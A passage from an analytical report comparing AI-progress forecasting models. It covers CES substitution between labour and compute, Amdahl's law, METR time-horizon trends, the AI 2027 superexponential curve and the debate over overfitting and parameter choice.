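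Measuring the same people repeatedly would help more than making another single estimate, and METR wants to survey the same participants again. Randomised trials would be better, but they are becoming expensive because developers now lose so much time when they work without AI. In a note for METR, Kwa suggests giving older AI systems the tasks that people now give to newer ones. That would show directly how many tasks each generation added, without relying on people's memories of how useful AI was a year earlier.

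## How far can one input replace another?

Two forecasters who agree on the automated fraction can still disagree about how much faster research would go. Suppose AI writes all the code at a company and people still choose the experiments. The forecasters might disagree about whether plentiful code makes up for the slow choice of experiments, for example by letting researchers try ten versions of an idea instead of working out which is best. They might also disagree about whether more researchers, human or AI, make up for a shortage of chips to run experiments on. A model needs a separate number for each of these problems, even though people call both of them bottlenecks.

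*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour replaces human labour across tasks that depend on one another, and leaves shortages of experiment compute to later research. The AI Futures Model also covers how far labour can replace compute, and assumes that both kinds of replacement are limited. Kwa's model assumes that automated tasks never make up for tasks that aren't automated, but that labour makes up for compute fairly easily.

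### What rho measures

Both numbers are values of rho (ρ) in a CES function, which combines two inputs, *A* and *B*, into an output:

output = (a × A^ρ + (1 − a) × B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight *a* is between 0 and 1. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and either input can fully replace the other. When ρ is below zero, a very large input raised to the power ρ is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the sum and the scarcer input limits the output. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, output depends only on the scarcer input, as with bicycle frames and pairs of wheels.

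As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, A^a × B^(1 − a). Increasing one input alone can raise output without limit if ρ is zero or higher, but only up to a ceiling if ρ is negative.

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The AI Futures Model's median ρ is −2 for coding tasks, which gives a σ of 0.33, and about −0.15 for labour and compute, which gives a σ of about 0.87.

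### When AI does some of the tasks for free

Suppose ten people each do one of ten equally important tasks. AI takes over nine of the tasks and does as much of them as anyone wants at no cost. All ten people move to the last task, which now gets ten times as much labor.

If tasks can't substitute for one another, output rises tenfold, because the last task still limits it. Kwa's formula for uplift, 1/(1 − f), gives this result when f is 0.9. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law, which gives a program's maximum speedup when only part of it runs faster.

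With ρ = −2, the formula raises each task's output to the power −2, averages the results, and raises that average to the power −1/2. The nine unlimited tasks contribute zero. The last task contributes 10^−2, or 0.01, so the average over the ten tasks is 0.001. Output therefore rises by a factor of 0.001^(−1/2), or about 32.

For any automated fraction f, the same steps give a speedup of (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1), which is (1 − f)^(−1.5) when ρ is −2. A factor of 1/(1 − f) comes from moving people to the remaining tasks. The other factor, (1 − f)^(1/ρ), comes from having far more of everything else, and is 3.2 at 90% automation.

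The next table also shows research output after diminishing returns to labour, using the middle value of Kwa's exponent, α = 0.21.

| Automated fraction | Labour, no substitution | Labour, ρ = −2 | Research output, no substitution | Research output, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 2.8x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 90% | 10x | 32x | 1.6x | 2.1x |
| 99% | 100x | 1,000x | 2.6x | 4.3x |

At 99% automation, estimates of labour that differ tenfold lead to estimates of research output that differ 1.6-fold. The AI Futures Model takes the square root of parallel labour, which shrinks the gap in a similar way, so 100x and 1,000x become 10x and 32x.

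The choice has a small effect on the date. The illustrative calculation above used Amdahl's law and put 99% automation in autumn 2032. Using the formula for ρ = −2 instead makes the date about four months earlier, in spring 2032.

That comparison assumes AI could do 40% of research tasks in January 2026 in both cases. Under Amdahl's law, 40% corresponds to an uplift of 1.67x. With ρ = −2, the same uplift requires AI to do only 29% of the tasks, because each automated task helps more. If the calculation starts from 29% and nothing else changes, it gives spring 2033, later than with no substitution.

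Kwa's assumption of no substitution is therefore conservative if someone estimates the automated fraction by counting tasks. If they infer it from uplift, as Kwa also suggests, the assumption can make the forecast earlier.

Both formulas also leave out the compute needed to run AI workers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, experiment compute and training compute. A company without enough chips to run its AI workers would get less than either formula predicts.

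### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists who study automation often get much smaller gains from a similar ρ. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a σ of 0.3, or a ρ of about −2.3, and call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In one of their examples, machines become infinitely productive at all the work now done by cognitive labour, which they put at a third of US output, but total output rises by only 18%. Doing the same for software, about 2% of the economy, raises output by less than 2%.

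Two differences other than ρ explain most of the gap from the 32-fold gain above. Jones and Tonetti consider automating a third of the economy, whereas the ten-person example automates 90% of the work. They also leave the freed workers out of the calculation, so their formula contains only the second part of the gain, (1 − f)^(1/ρ). For the ten-person team, their formula gives a gain of 2.7x. Moving the nine freed people to the last task raises the gain to 27x.

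Jones and Tonetti also use their model to explain past growth. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and about 80% in 2023. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950 but the machines had kept improving, at least 87% of the sector's productivity growth since then would not have happened.

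This fits the idea that better machines help little until they take over more tasks. But the calculation assumes a value for σ, and with a σ of 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57%. The paper is also preliminary, and its numbers may change.

Jones and Tonetti simulate AI that continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even when income does become infinite, weak links delay it by decades.

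In the first simulation, the results look the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3%. The equivalent choice in AI timeline models is whether to set the ceiling of the automation curve at 105% or 100%. That choice can change the predicted date by almost two years, because automation moves much faster in these models.

A reader of Kwa's note, who cited this kind of economic research, expected bottlenecks to be crucial and generalised Kwa's equations to include them. This delayed the forecast date by only perhaps two years. Most of the other adjustments to Kwa's model considered so far moved the date less, but the gap between his forecast and the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's first simulation is far larger.

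Kwa replied that the main disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is probably about whether AI research is much easier to automate than tasks in the general economy. In their model, new ideas come from the same mix of goods as everything else, so research can't be automated much earlier than the rest of the economy. Someone could accept their value of σ and still expect AI companies to automate most of their own research by the early 2030s.

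### Evidence from programmers

Software development provides more direct evidence about complementary tasks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. This avoided a comparison group that might have been using AI privately.

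The gains shrank at each step from writing code to releasing software. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (sets of changes saved together), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that this pattern fits a σ of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next step, or a ρ of −3. This is somewhat lower than the AI Futures Model's ρ of −2. In the formula for free AI work, it gives a speedup of 22x at 90% automation, compared with 10x under Amdahl's law and 32x for ρ = −2. They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen moderately but total use had not risen.

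The GitHub data cover ordinary software. A release may need reviews and approvals that a research experiment doesn't, and a research group can use untidy code once and throw it away. So the estimate is more useful as a warning about counting code than as a value in a model of AI research.

In July 2026, Kwa drew a different conclusion from the eightfold increase in Anthropic's merged code. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding, and each experiment needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If AI made coding instant, the researcher could do twice as much of the other work, so the amount of useful code could at most double. An eightfold increase requires some substitution between coding and other work.

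Kwa then calculated how much substitution the figure requires. If σ is 0.3, AI would have to make coding about 114 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. If σ is 0.5, the speedup would be 23-fold and the share of time 17%. He thinks the true speedup is below 23-fold and the true share above 17%, so he concludes that σ is at least 0.5, which is equivalent to ρ being at least −1.

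The July estimate is some evidence that his February model is too strict in assuming no substitution between tasks. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because coding and non-coding are broad categories, and a researcher may be able to substitute one for the other even if some tasks within them are indispensable.

The GitHub results weaken this evidence. Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so that a large increase in code means the extra code was worth writing. On GitHub, a 17-fold increase in lines of code came with 1.3 times as many releases. Judging by lines of code alone would greatly overestimate how far code could replace other work. Kwa adds that Anthropic's researchers may write more code than their research needs because coding with AI is fun.

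A single ρ may also be too simple. Epoch's *GATE* uses one constant value for how human and AI labour combine, but its developers expect the real relationship to be more complex and to change over time. A company that has had AI coders for five years will presumably have reorganised its research to need less of the work people still do.

### More labour on the same chips

A company can run short of compute for experiments no matter how much research labour it has. But better researchers may need fewer experiments because they plan them more carefully, or may learn as much from small experiments as others do from large ones.

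The next table compares Kwa's Cobb-Douglas function (ρ = 0) with the AI Futures Model's median ρ of −0.15 and two other values, all with compute fixed. The AI Futures Model's plausible range for ρ includes zero. The table uses a labour weight of 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, and omits the further diminishing returns that both models apply.

| ρ | Labour up 10x | Labour up 100x | Labour up a million times | Unlimited labour |
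|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.8x | 3.2x | 32x | No ceiling |
| −0.05 | 1.7x | 2.9x | 14x | 315x |
| −0.15 | 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.2x | 6.8x |
| −0.3 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.6x | 2.6x |

The choice of ρ makes a modest difference to research output when labour increases by up to 100-fold. With a millionfold increase, Cobb-Douglas gives six times as much research as a ρ of −0.15. With unlimited labour, Cobb-Douglas gives unlimited research, while a ρ of −0.05 caps it at 315 times its starting level and a ρ of −0.15 caps it at 6.8 times. Those two values of ρ would be hard to distinguish using data from companies whose labour had grown tenfold.

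The ceiling also rises with labour's weight. Kwa's range for that weight is 0.12 to 0.35, and at a ρ of −0.15 the ceiling is 2.3x at the low end and 18x at the high end.

Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that uses the Cobb-Douglas form with exponents of about 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. The labour exponent is much higher than 0.25 because it applies to serial uplift. With the AI Futures Model's square-root conversion, the exponent on extra staff is about 0.27.

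With these exponents, making researchers 2.83 times as fast makes progress only 1.77 times as fast on the same chips. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as fast. Kwa thinks this helps explain how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall rate of progress, even if its researchers had become more than twice as productive.

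### Kwa's defence of the simpler function

Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model doesn't simply use Cobb-Douglas. In Kwa's account for METR, Lifland answered that Cobb-Douglas would allow infinite progress if compute became infinite while labour stayed the same, which he considers implausible.

Kwa doesn't find it so implausible. He guesses that a company with infinite compute would reach superintelligence in days to weeks, a speedup of 100- to 1,000-fold. After that, it might take only months to develop algorithms that humans would need billions of years to develop with today's compute. This is hard to assess because no experiment resembles it. The case that matters for self-improving AI is also the opposite one, with vast labour and limited compute.

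His other argument is stronger. In his model, the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, and the two functions give similar results over that range.

The illustrative calculation supports him. By autumn 2032, effective labour has grown only about three times as much as compute. With a weight of 0.25 on labour, a ρ of −0.15 lowers research output by less than 2% compared with Cobb-Douglas, which delays 99% automation by about a week. Even if labour and compute couldn't replace each other at all, it would arrive in December 2032 instead of autumn, provided neither input was in surplus at the start.

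Compute bottlenecks therefore have little effect on Kwa's date as long as companies keep buying chips as fast as he assumes. If they buy chips more slowly, the date moves later mainly because there is less compute, whichever function the modeller uses.

Lifland replied that Kwa's argument doesn't hold in the AI Futures Model, because that model allows AI to automate coding fully. While people still do 1% of the work, the number of people limits effective labour. Once AI does all of it, a company can add as much labour as its chips can run, and better software gets more labour out of each chip. The ratio of labour to compute can then change by far more than 100-fold. Lifland accepted that Cobb-Douglas is a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, where full automation never happens.

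Suppose that after reaching 99% in the illustrative calculation, the company automated the remaining work and its research labour grew another thousandfold on the same chips. Research output would grow 5.6-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.8-fold with a ρ of −0.15. Cobb-Douglas is therefore good enough for estimating when AI research becomes automated but unreliable just afterwards, when people most want to know how fast progress will be.

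### Do AI companies treat chips and researchers as substitutes?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how much AI companies change their ratio of compute to researchers when the relative price of the two changes. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can replace one with the other should use much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

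They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, average wages, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies greatly increased their compute per employee. From this, they estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

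In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its largest. As those models grow, a realistic test needs more compute, so each experiment has become more expensive even though each calculation has become cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

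They then repeated both estimates with different samples and assumptions.

| Data used | σ for research compute and labour | σ for large experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimate of 0.89 is below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. It corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, close to the AI Futures Model's median, and its margin of error includes Cobb-Douglas. So even without the second version, changing how compute is priced can shift the result from strong substitutes to slight complements.

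The second version has a more serious weakness. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate badly wrong. It also means that they explain research compute partly with training compute, from which they calculated it. The second version therefore gains little support from its very close fit, which accounts for 98% of the variation.

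The first version has better data but ignores the growing size of experiments. How much that matters depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Extra researchers can keep making progress with small tests if algorithms that work at a thousandth of full size reliably work at full size, but not if important effects appear only at full size.

These estimates bear on whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible. Whitfill and Wu use this term for software that keeps improving faster and faster on a fixed set of chips after AI can do all the research. Their conditions for it translate roughly into Kwa's symbols, where β measures how quickly research gets harder, α is the exponent on labour and ζ is the exponent on compute.

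| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion | At the middle of Kwa's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ below 1) | β below 0 | No, β is 0.65 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | α greater than β | No, 0.21 is less than 0.65 |
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | α + ζ greater than β | Yes, 0.9 is greater than 0.65 |

If the inputs are complements, an explosion requires research to get easier as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible, but if they are substitutes, it happens with fairly ordinary parameter values. Their two versions therefore give opposite answers about whether to expect an explosion, and the data aren't enough to tell which version is right. In the AI Futures Model, progress can accelerate even if the inputs are complements, because improving research taste gets more progress out of each experiment.

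*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It also cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates of how far growth in research labour outpaces the rising difficulty of research. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates after full automation, and their central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. But these estimates rely on the assumption that extra labour can keep raising research output on the same chips, so they can't settle whether compute would limit progress.

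A controlled experiment would be better evidence than company accounts. An AI company could give some research teams several times as much compute as others, or more AI assistance with the same compute, and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials to estimate σ. But even a good trial would cover changes of perhaps tenfold. In that range, the table for fixed compute shows almost no difference between a ceiling of 6.8x and no ceiling, so the trial might not distinguish the two.

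## Can the data support that many parameters?

The best-known data on AI progress are METR's measurements of time horizon, and forecasters have drawn very different curves through them. In 2025 this led to a long public argument about the model behind the *AI 2027* timeline forecast, which Eli Lifland wrote with Nikola Jurkovic. Critics said the model's parameters went far beyond the evidence. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a model limited to what the data could establish would leave out much of what matters.

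### METR's straight line

The simplest rival to the *AI 2027* model is METR's own trend. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fitted an S-shaped curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and read off the system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When the horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates, they lie close to a straight line, so they have grown exponentially. The line has two parameters, a level and a slope, and the slope corresponds to a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

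Even fitting a two-parameter line requires choosing which systems to include. METR noted in 2025 that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate rested on six data points. METR's January 2026 update supported the estimate, with the horizons of recent systems doubling roughly every 3.5 months. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is 52 months at the old rate and 26 at the new one. The choice of the first year of data therefore affected the forecast as much as an influential parameter would, although it is not in the equation.

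### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the two methods in the *AI 2027* model extrapolated the time horizon at an 80% success rate from 15 minutes to the length needed for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic estimated that length at 1.5 months, and Lifland at ten years. They gave a probability of about 40–45% to exponential growth and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

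The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the one after that 3.65. The total time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n − 1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

As *n* grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. In general, it becomes infinite after a time T0/α, where T0 is the length of the first doubling and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before.

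The forecast's write-up described this rule in words. The physicist and blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned it into an equation for the horizon *H* after time *t*:

H = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

*H0* is the starting horizon. The equation stops making sense for dates after the singularity: titotal entered 2030 and got a negative number with an imaginary part.

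The next table compares the curve with an exponential that starts at the same point and keeps doubling every 4.5 months. Neither column includes any speedup from AI helping with research, which the model added separately.

| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential, α = 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.2 |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours | 3.7 |
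| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years | 155 |
| 44 | 219 hours | 9 million working years | 86 million |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite | Infinite |

The starting horizon doesn't appear in T0/α, so it has no effect on when the singularity arrives. Starting AI at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would put it 36 doublings further back. That would delay a ten-year horizon by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by about eight months on the superexponential curve.

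A Reddit user tried this starting point in the full simulation. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median moved because more than half of the simulations didn't use the superexponential curve. Lifland later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. He said he would have considered strongly superexponential growth much less likely if AI had been that weak, so his choice of curve depended on the current horizon. This is sensible, but the code didn't include that dependence.

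An equation that breaks down in 2029 can still be a good approximation for 2026, as titotal accepts, but it needs some independent support. The main argument for this equation was that longer tasks demand few extra skills. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the 10% figure fits the claim. Neither side had measurements, but titotal doubted the claim because language models learn from examples, and people have written many tutorials and worked examples for short programming jobs but few for year-long projects.

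The last few months of the curve are especially hard to explain. The horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, which leaves little time to install more chips or train a new system. AI's help with research can't be the reason, because the model accounts for that separately. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's method understates progress on long tasks, but it still considers growth to infinity at a finite date not very well supported for METR's measure.

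### Eleven points and many curves

To test how well the data could determine the curve's shape, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 points. One was the superexponential, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.38%. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", also grows faster than an exponential but never becomes infinite. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite horizon and the quadexp gives one of a few months.

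A second test used six curves, each with a story about why it might be right and, in some cases, why some of the data should be ignored.

| Curve | Reasoning | 1.5-month horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, α = 20% | Growth of 2024–25 is real; the earliest points are too small to matter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential with Jurkovic's median values | Doublings get easier and AI speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
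| Fast exponential | Growth of 2024–25 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Progress speeds up slowly | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | Recent gains run out | Never | Never |

The dates run from less than a year away to never, and titotal endorsed none of them. The exercise shows that the 11 points weren't enough to choose between the six curves. It doesn't show that a forecaster should give the curves equal probability, because some are less plausible than others, and titotal calls the 10-hour ceiling arbitrary. AI hadn't replaced any leading company's coders by mid-2026, so the two fastest curves have already failed, at least by Jurkovic's threshold.

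The model had many more parameters than these curves. By titotal's count, the time-horizon method used nine. The more complicated method, which Lifland and Jurkovic preferred, added about five more, such as how long AI would take to go from well-specified coding tasks to large and messy ones.

### Three faults called overfitting

Critics who call a timeline model overfitted may mean that it fits noise, that the data can't determine its parameters, or that its authors chose parameters that produce the answer they already believed. These faults have different remedies, and a model can have one without the others.

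Statisticians normally use "overfitting" to mean fitting noise. A polynomial with 11 coefficients can pass exactly through all 11 of METR's original points, including whatever errors they contain, and would probably give an absurd time horizon for the following year. *AI 2027* set most of its model's parameters by judgement, so the model was hardly overfitted in this sense. titotal found that its median superexponential curve didn't even match the old data once the AI speedups were included.

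The starting doubling time of 4.5 months was a possible exception. It relied on the rapid growth of 2024–25. titotal warned that the growth could be noise or a temporary bump, but later data suggest it was neither.

A parameter is underdetermined when very different values, or a different curve without that parameter, fit the data about equally well. The quadexp shows that α was underdetermined. A better fitting method can't solve this, because the information isn't in the data. The forecaster can only use a range of values and accept a wider spread of dates. The original model instead fixed α at 10% in every superexponential simulation. Lifland's revised version, which appeared by June 2025, gave it a range.

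Setting parameters by hand can bias even an honest modeller's forecast. Someone who expects AI to automate coding soon will tend to find fast values reasonable, and the model will then produce an early date. titotal warns that a complicated model that doesn't justify its complications risks "smuggling in the answer you want". The *AI 2027* forecast contained some evidence of this. When forecasters from FutureSearch supplied their own parameter values, the model's median was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 with its authors' values. The equations were the same, so the difference of four or five years came from the choice of parameter values.

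The model reflected its authors' beliefs but also influenced them. Kokotajlo originally chose 2027 for the scenario because it was his median date for AGI. He moved that median to 2028 before publication, in significant part because of the timeline model. The group developed the model and the scenario in parallel and says it would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

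The table applies the three faults to the models in this comparison.

| Model | Fits noise? | Parameters the data can't determine | Room for prior beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's exponential | Slightly, if fitted to a few recent systems | None, if growth really is exponential | Years of data to include; horizon needed for the milestone |
| *AI 2027* model | Hardly | α, among others | Large, with no range for α |
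| AI Futures Model | Hardly | Many, including how fast doublings get easier | Large, but users can change the values |
| Kwa's model | Hardly | 1/v and β | Smaller, but his ranges exclude some outcomes |

The AI Futures Model inherited the *AI 2027* model's main difficulty. As METR noted in January 2026, there is little data on exactly how superexponential time horizon growth will be. The model represents that uncertainty with a range, which is better than a fixed 10%, but people still choose the range by hand.

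New evidence can reduce the problem without removing any parameters. For example, the AI Futures Project kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. One observation can't determine 33 parameters, but it can rule out many combinations of values that looked reasonable beforehand.

Kwa's eight-parameter model has the same problem, because the data leave β and 1/v underdetermined. It is still easier to judge, since most of the uncertainty comes from those two numbers, which a reader can vary in an afternoon. The number of parameters doesn't show how much a forecast depends on each one. A parameter unsupported by data matters little if the predicted date barely depends on it, but α alone could dominate the early part of the *AI 2027* forecast.

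### The case for using judgement

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that more empirical validation would be good, but said it wasn't feasible for every factor that matters. Nobody had data on how hard year-long tasks would be for AI, yet their difficulty could change the predicted date a great deal. Leaving α out would also have been a guess, because it amounts to setting α to zero.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also defended adjusting estimates with knowledge from outside the data. The clearest case was RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR that the more complicated method used as an early milestone. titotal showed that a logistic curve fitted to the best AI scores levelled off almost immediately, at about 0.5. They replied that the reference solutions score 1.0 and that much higher scores seem possible, so they saw no reason to give that fit any weight. They were right to reject it,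 and titotal didn't believe it either. titotal made the fit to show that you can't tell where a logistic curve will level off using only data from before it bends.

The ceiling they chose instead was 2.0, and titotal had a good objection to the way they tested it. They tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and found that the forecast hardly changed. But the milestone was a score of 1.5, so every ceiling they tried was high enough for AI to pass it. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have got there. Outside knowledge could rule out 0.5 without showing that the answer was safe from other reasonable guesses. (The simulation didn't use the fitted curve anyway, because each forecaster entered a date for the milestone directly.)

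Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary and that the model would ideally include uncertainty about it. They found the quadexp less plausible than their own curve. Lifland also noted that someone who was very confident that doublings don't get easier, but accepted the rest of the model, would still give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. α therefore affected the probability of an early date but didn't alone determine whether one was possible.

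They thought the argument for easier doublings was strongest for very long tasks. Going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems likely to be much easier than going from one day to ten days, but the comparison is less clear for one week and ten weeks. Lifland's revised version therefore let superexponential growth begin later in some simulations. titotal found this bizarre, because the recent acceleration could then no longer be a reason to expect superexponential growth. The delay makes sense if the argument is about the nature of long tasks, but it also moves the superexponential growth to horizons that nobody has measured.

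They defended publishing the model by calling it the "least bad" one available and saying that writing down its assumptions let other people find mistakes. They paid titotal $500 for finding some. Lifland also agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts. He had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He still didn't think it was feasible to predict AGI by simple extrapolation alone.

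The reply rebuts the demand that forecasters use only what they can fit. In 2025, the fit to METR's whole series gave a doubling time of seven months. Lifland and Jurkovic judged 4.5 months a better guide to the near future, and later measurements favoured their estimate. The reply doesn't justify the fixed 10%, however. If nobody has data on a parameter, a wide range is the honest way to include it, and the resulting median will mostly reflect the beliefs of whoever chose the range.

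### Has more data settled the argument?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's series had grown to 26 AI systems and 228 tasks when it ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Even these data have not distinguished exponential from moderately superexponential growth.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests this directly by fitting four trajectory shapes to the data from METR's January 2026 update, including GPT-5.2. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together. All four shapes fitted about equally well. The table gives the mean date at which each shape reaches two 50% time horizons, one of which, 125 years, is a possible requirement for the AI Futures Model's Automated Coder.

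| Shape of growth | Parameters for the trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, as in the quadexp | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data barely changed the initial assumption about that date. Someone who began by expecting a singularity in 2029 would have got 2029 back, and the same would presumably have happened with 2040.

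Kwa commented that METR had data going back to 2019 and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. When the author added the older systems, the four shapes still fitted about equally well. But the trend had a visible kink, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

The curves are hard to tell apart partly because they differ so little at first. The *AI 2027* curve and the exponential it is compared with differ by a factor of only 1.2 after a year. In its January update, METR (2026) put the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times the central estimate. Two months later, METR (2026) described the correction of a modelling mistake that had lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. That correction is about as large as the first-year difference between the curves, and it applied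 mainly to the points that show whether the trend is bending.

After two years, the curves are at 10 and 38 hours, a 3.7-fold gap. That gap would be easier to detect, but METR's longest tasks take only about 30 hours. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In the discussion of the four shapes, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

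The number of test runs also overstates how much information the data contain. METR has each system attempt a task several times. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than trying a new one.

Their analysis is also relevant to whether doublings get easier. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, a range of almost four doublings, but rises fairly steadily for shorter and longer tasks. So some doublings have been much easier than others, but the data don't show each one getting easier by a constant percentage. The flat stretch may only be a quirk of METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be another flat stretch,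 or an unusually steep one, beyond 30 hours.

There are newer results on the slow curves. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading systems and found that growth had already begun to slow in June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but the comparison favours their curve because the two fits minimised different errors. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, so the few systems with the longest horizons dominated the fit, whereas METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. They acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair and that data alone couldn't rule out either shape.

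They also fitted a model that separates the basic ability of language models from the gains from training them to reason step by step. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. In November 2026, METR updated its chart with much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which counts against a plateau in mid-2026. The evidence is strongest for tasks whose results a computer can check. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the study useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a longer series may not keep getting more informative.

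The remaining uncertainty matters more the longer the horizon a forecaster thinks full automation of coding requires. In the comparison of four shapes, the exponential and the quadratic reach a one-month horizon only ten months apart, so a forecaster who considers one month enough loses little by using METR's two parameters. The gap grows to more than two and a half years for a 125-year horizon, and a forecaster who requires that much has to choose the shape by judgement.

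## Do simple models forecast better in other fields?

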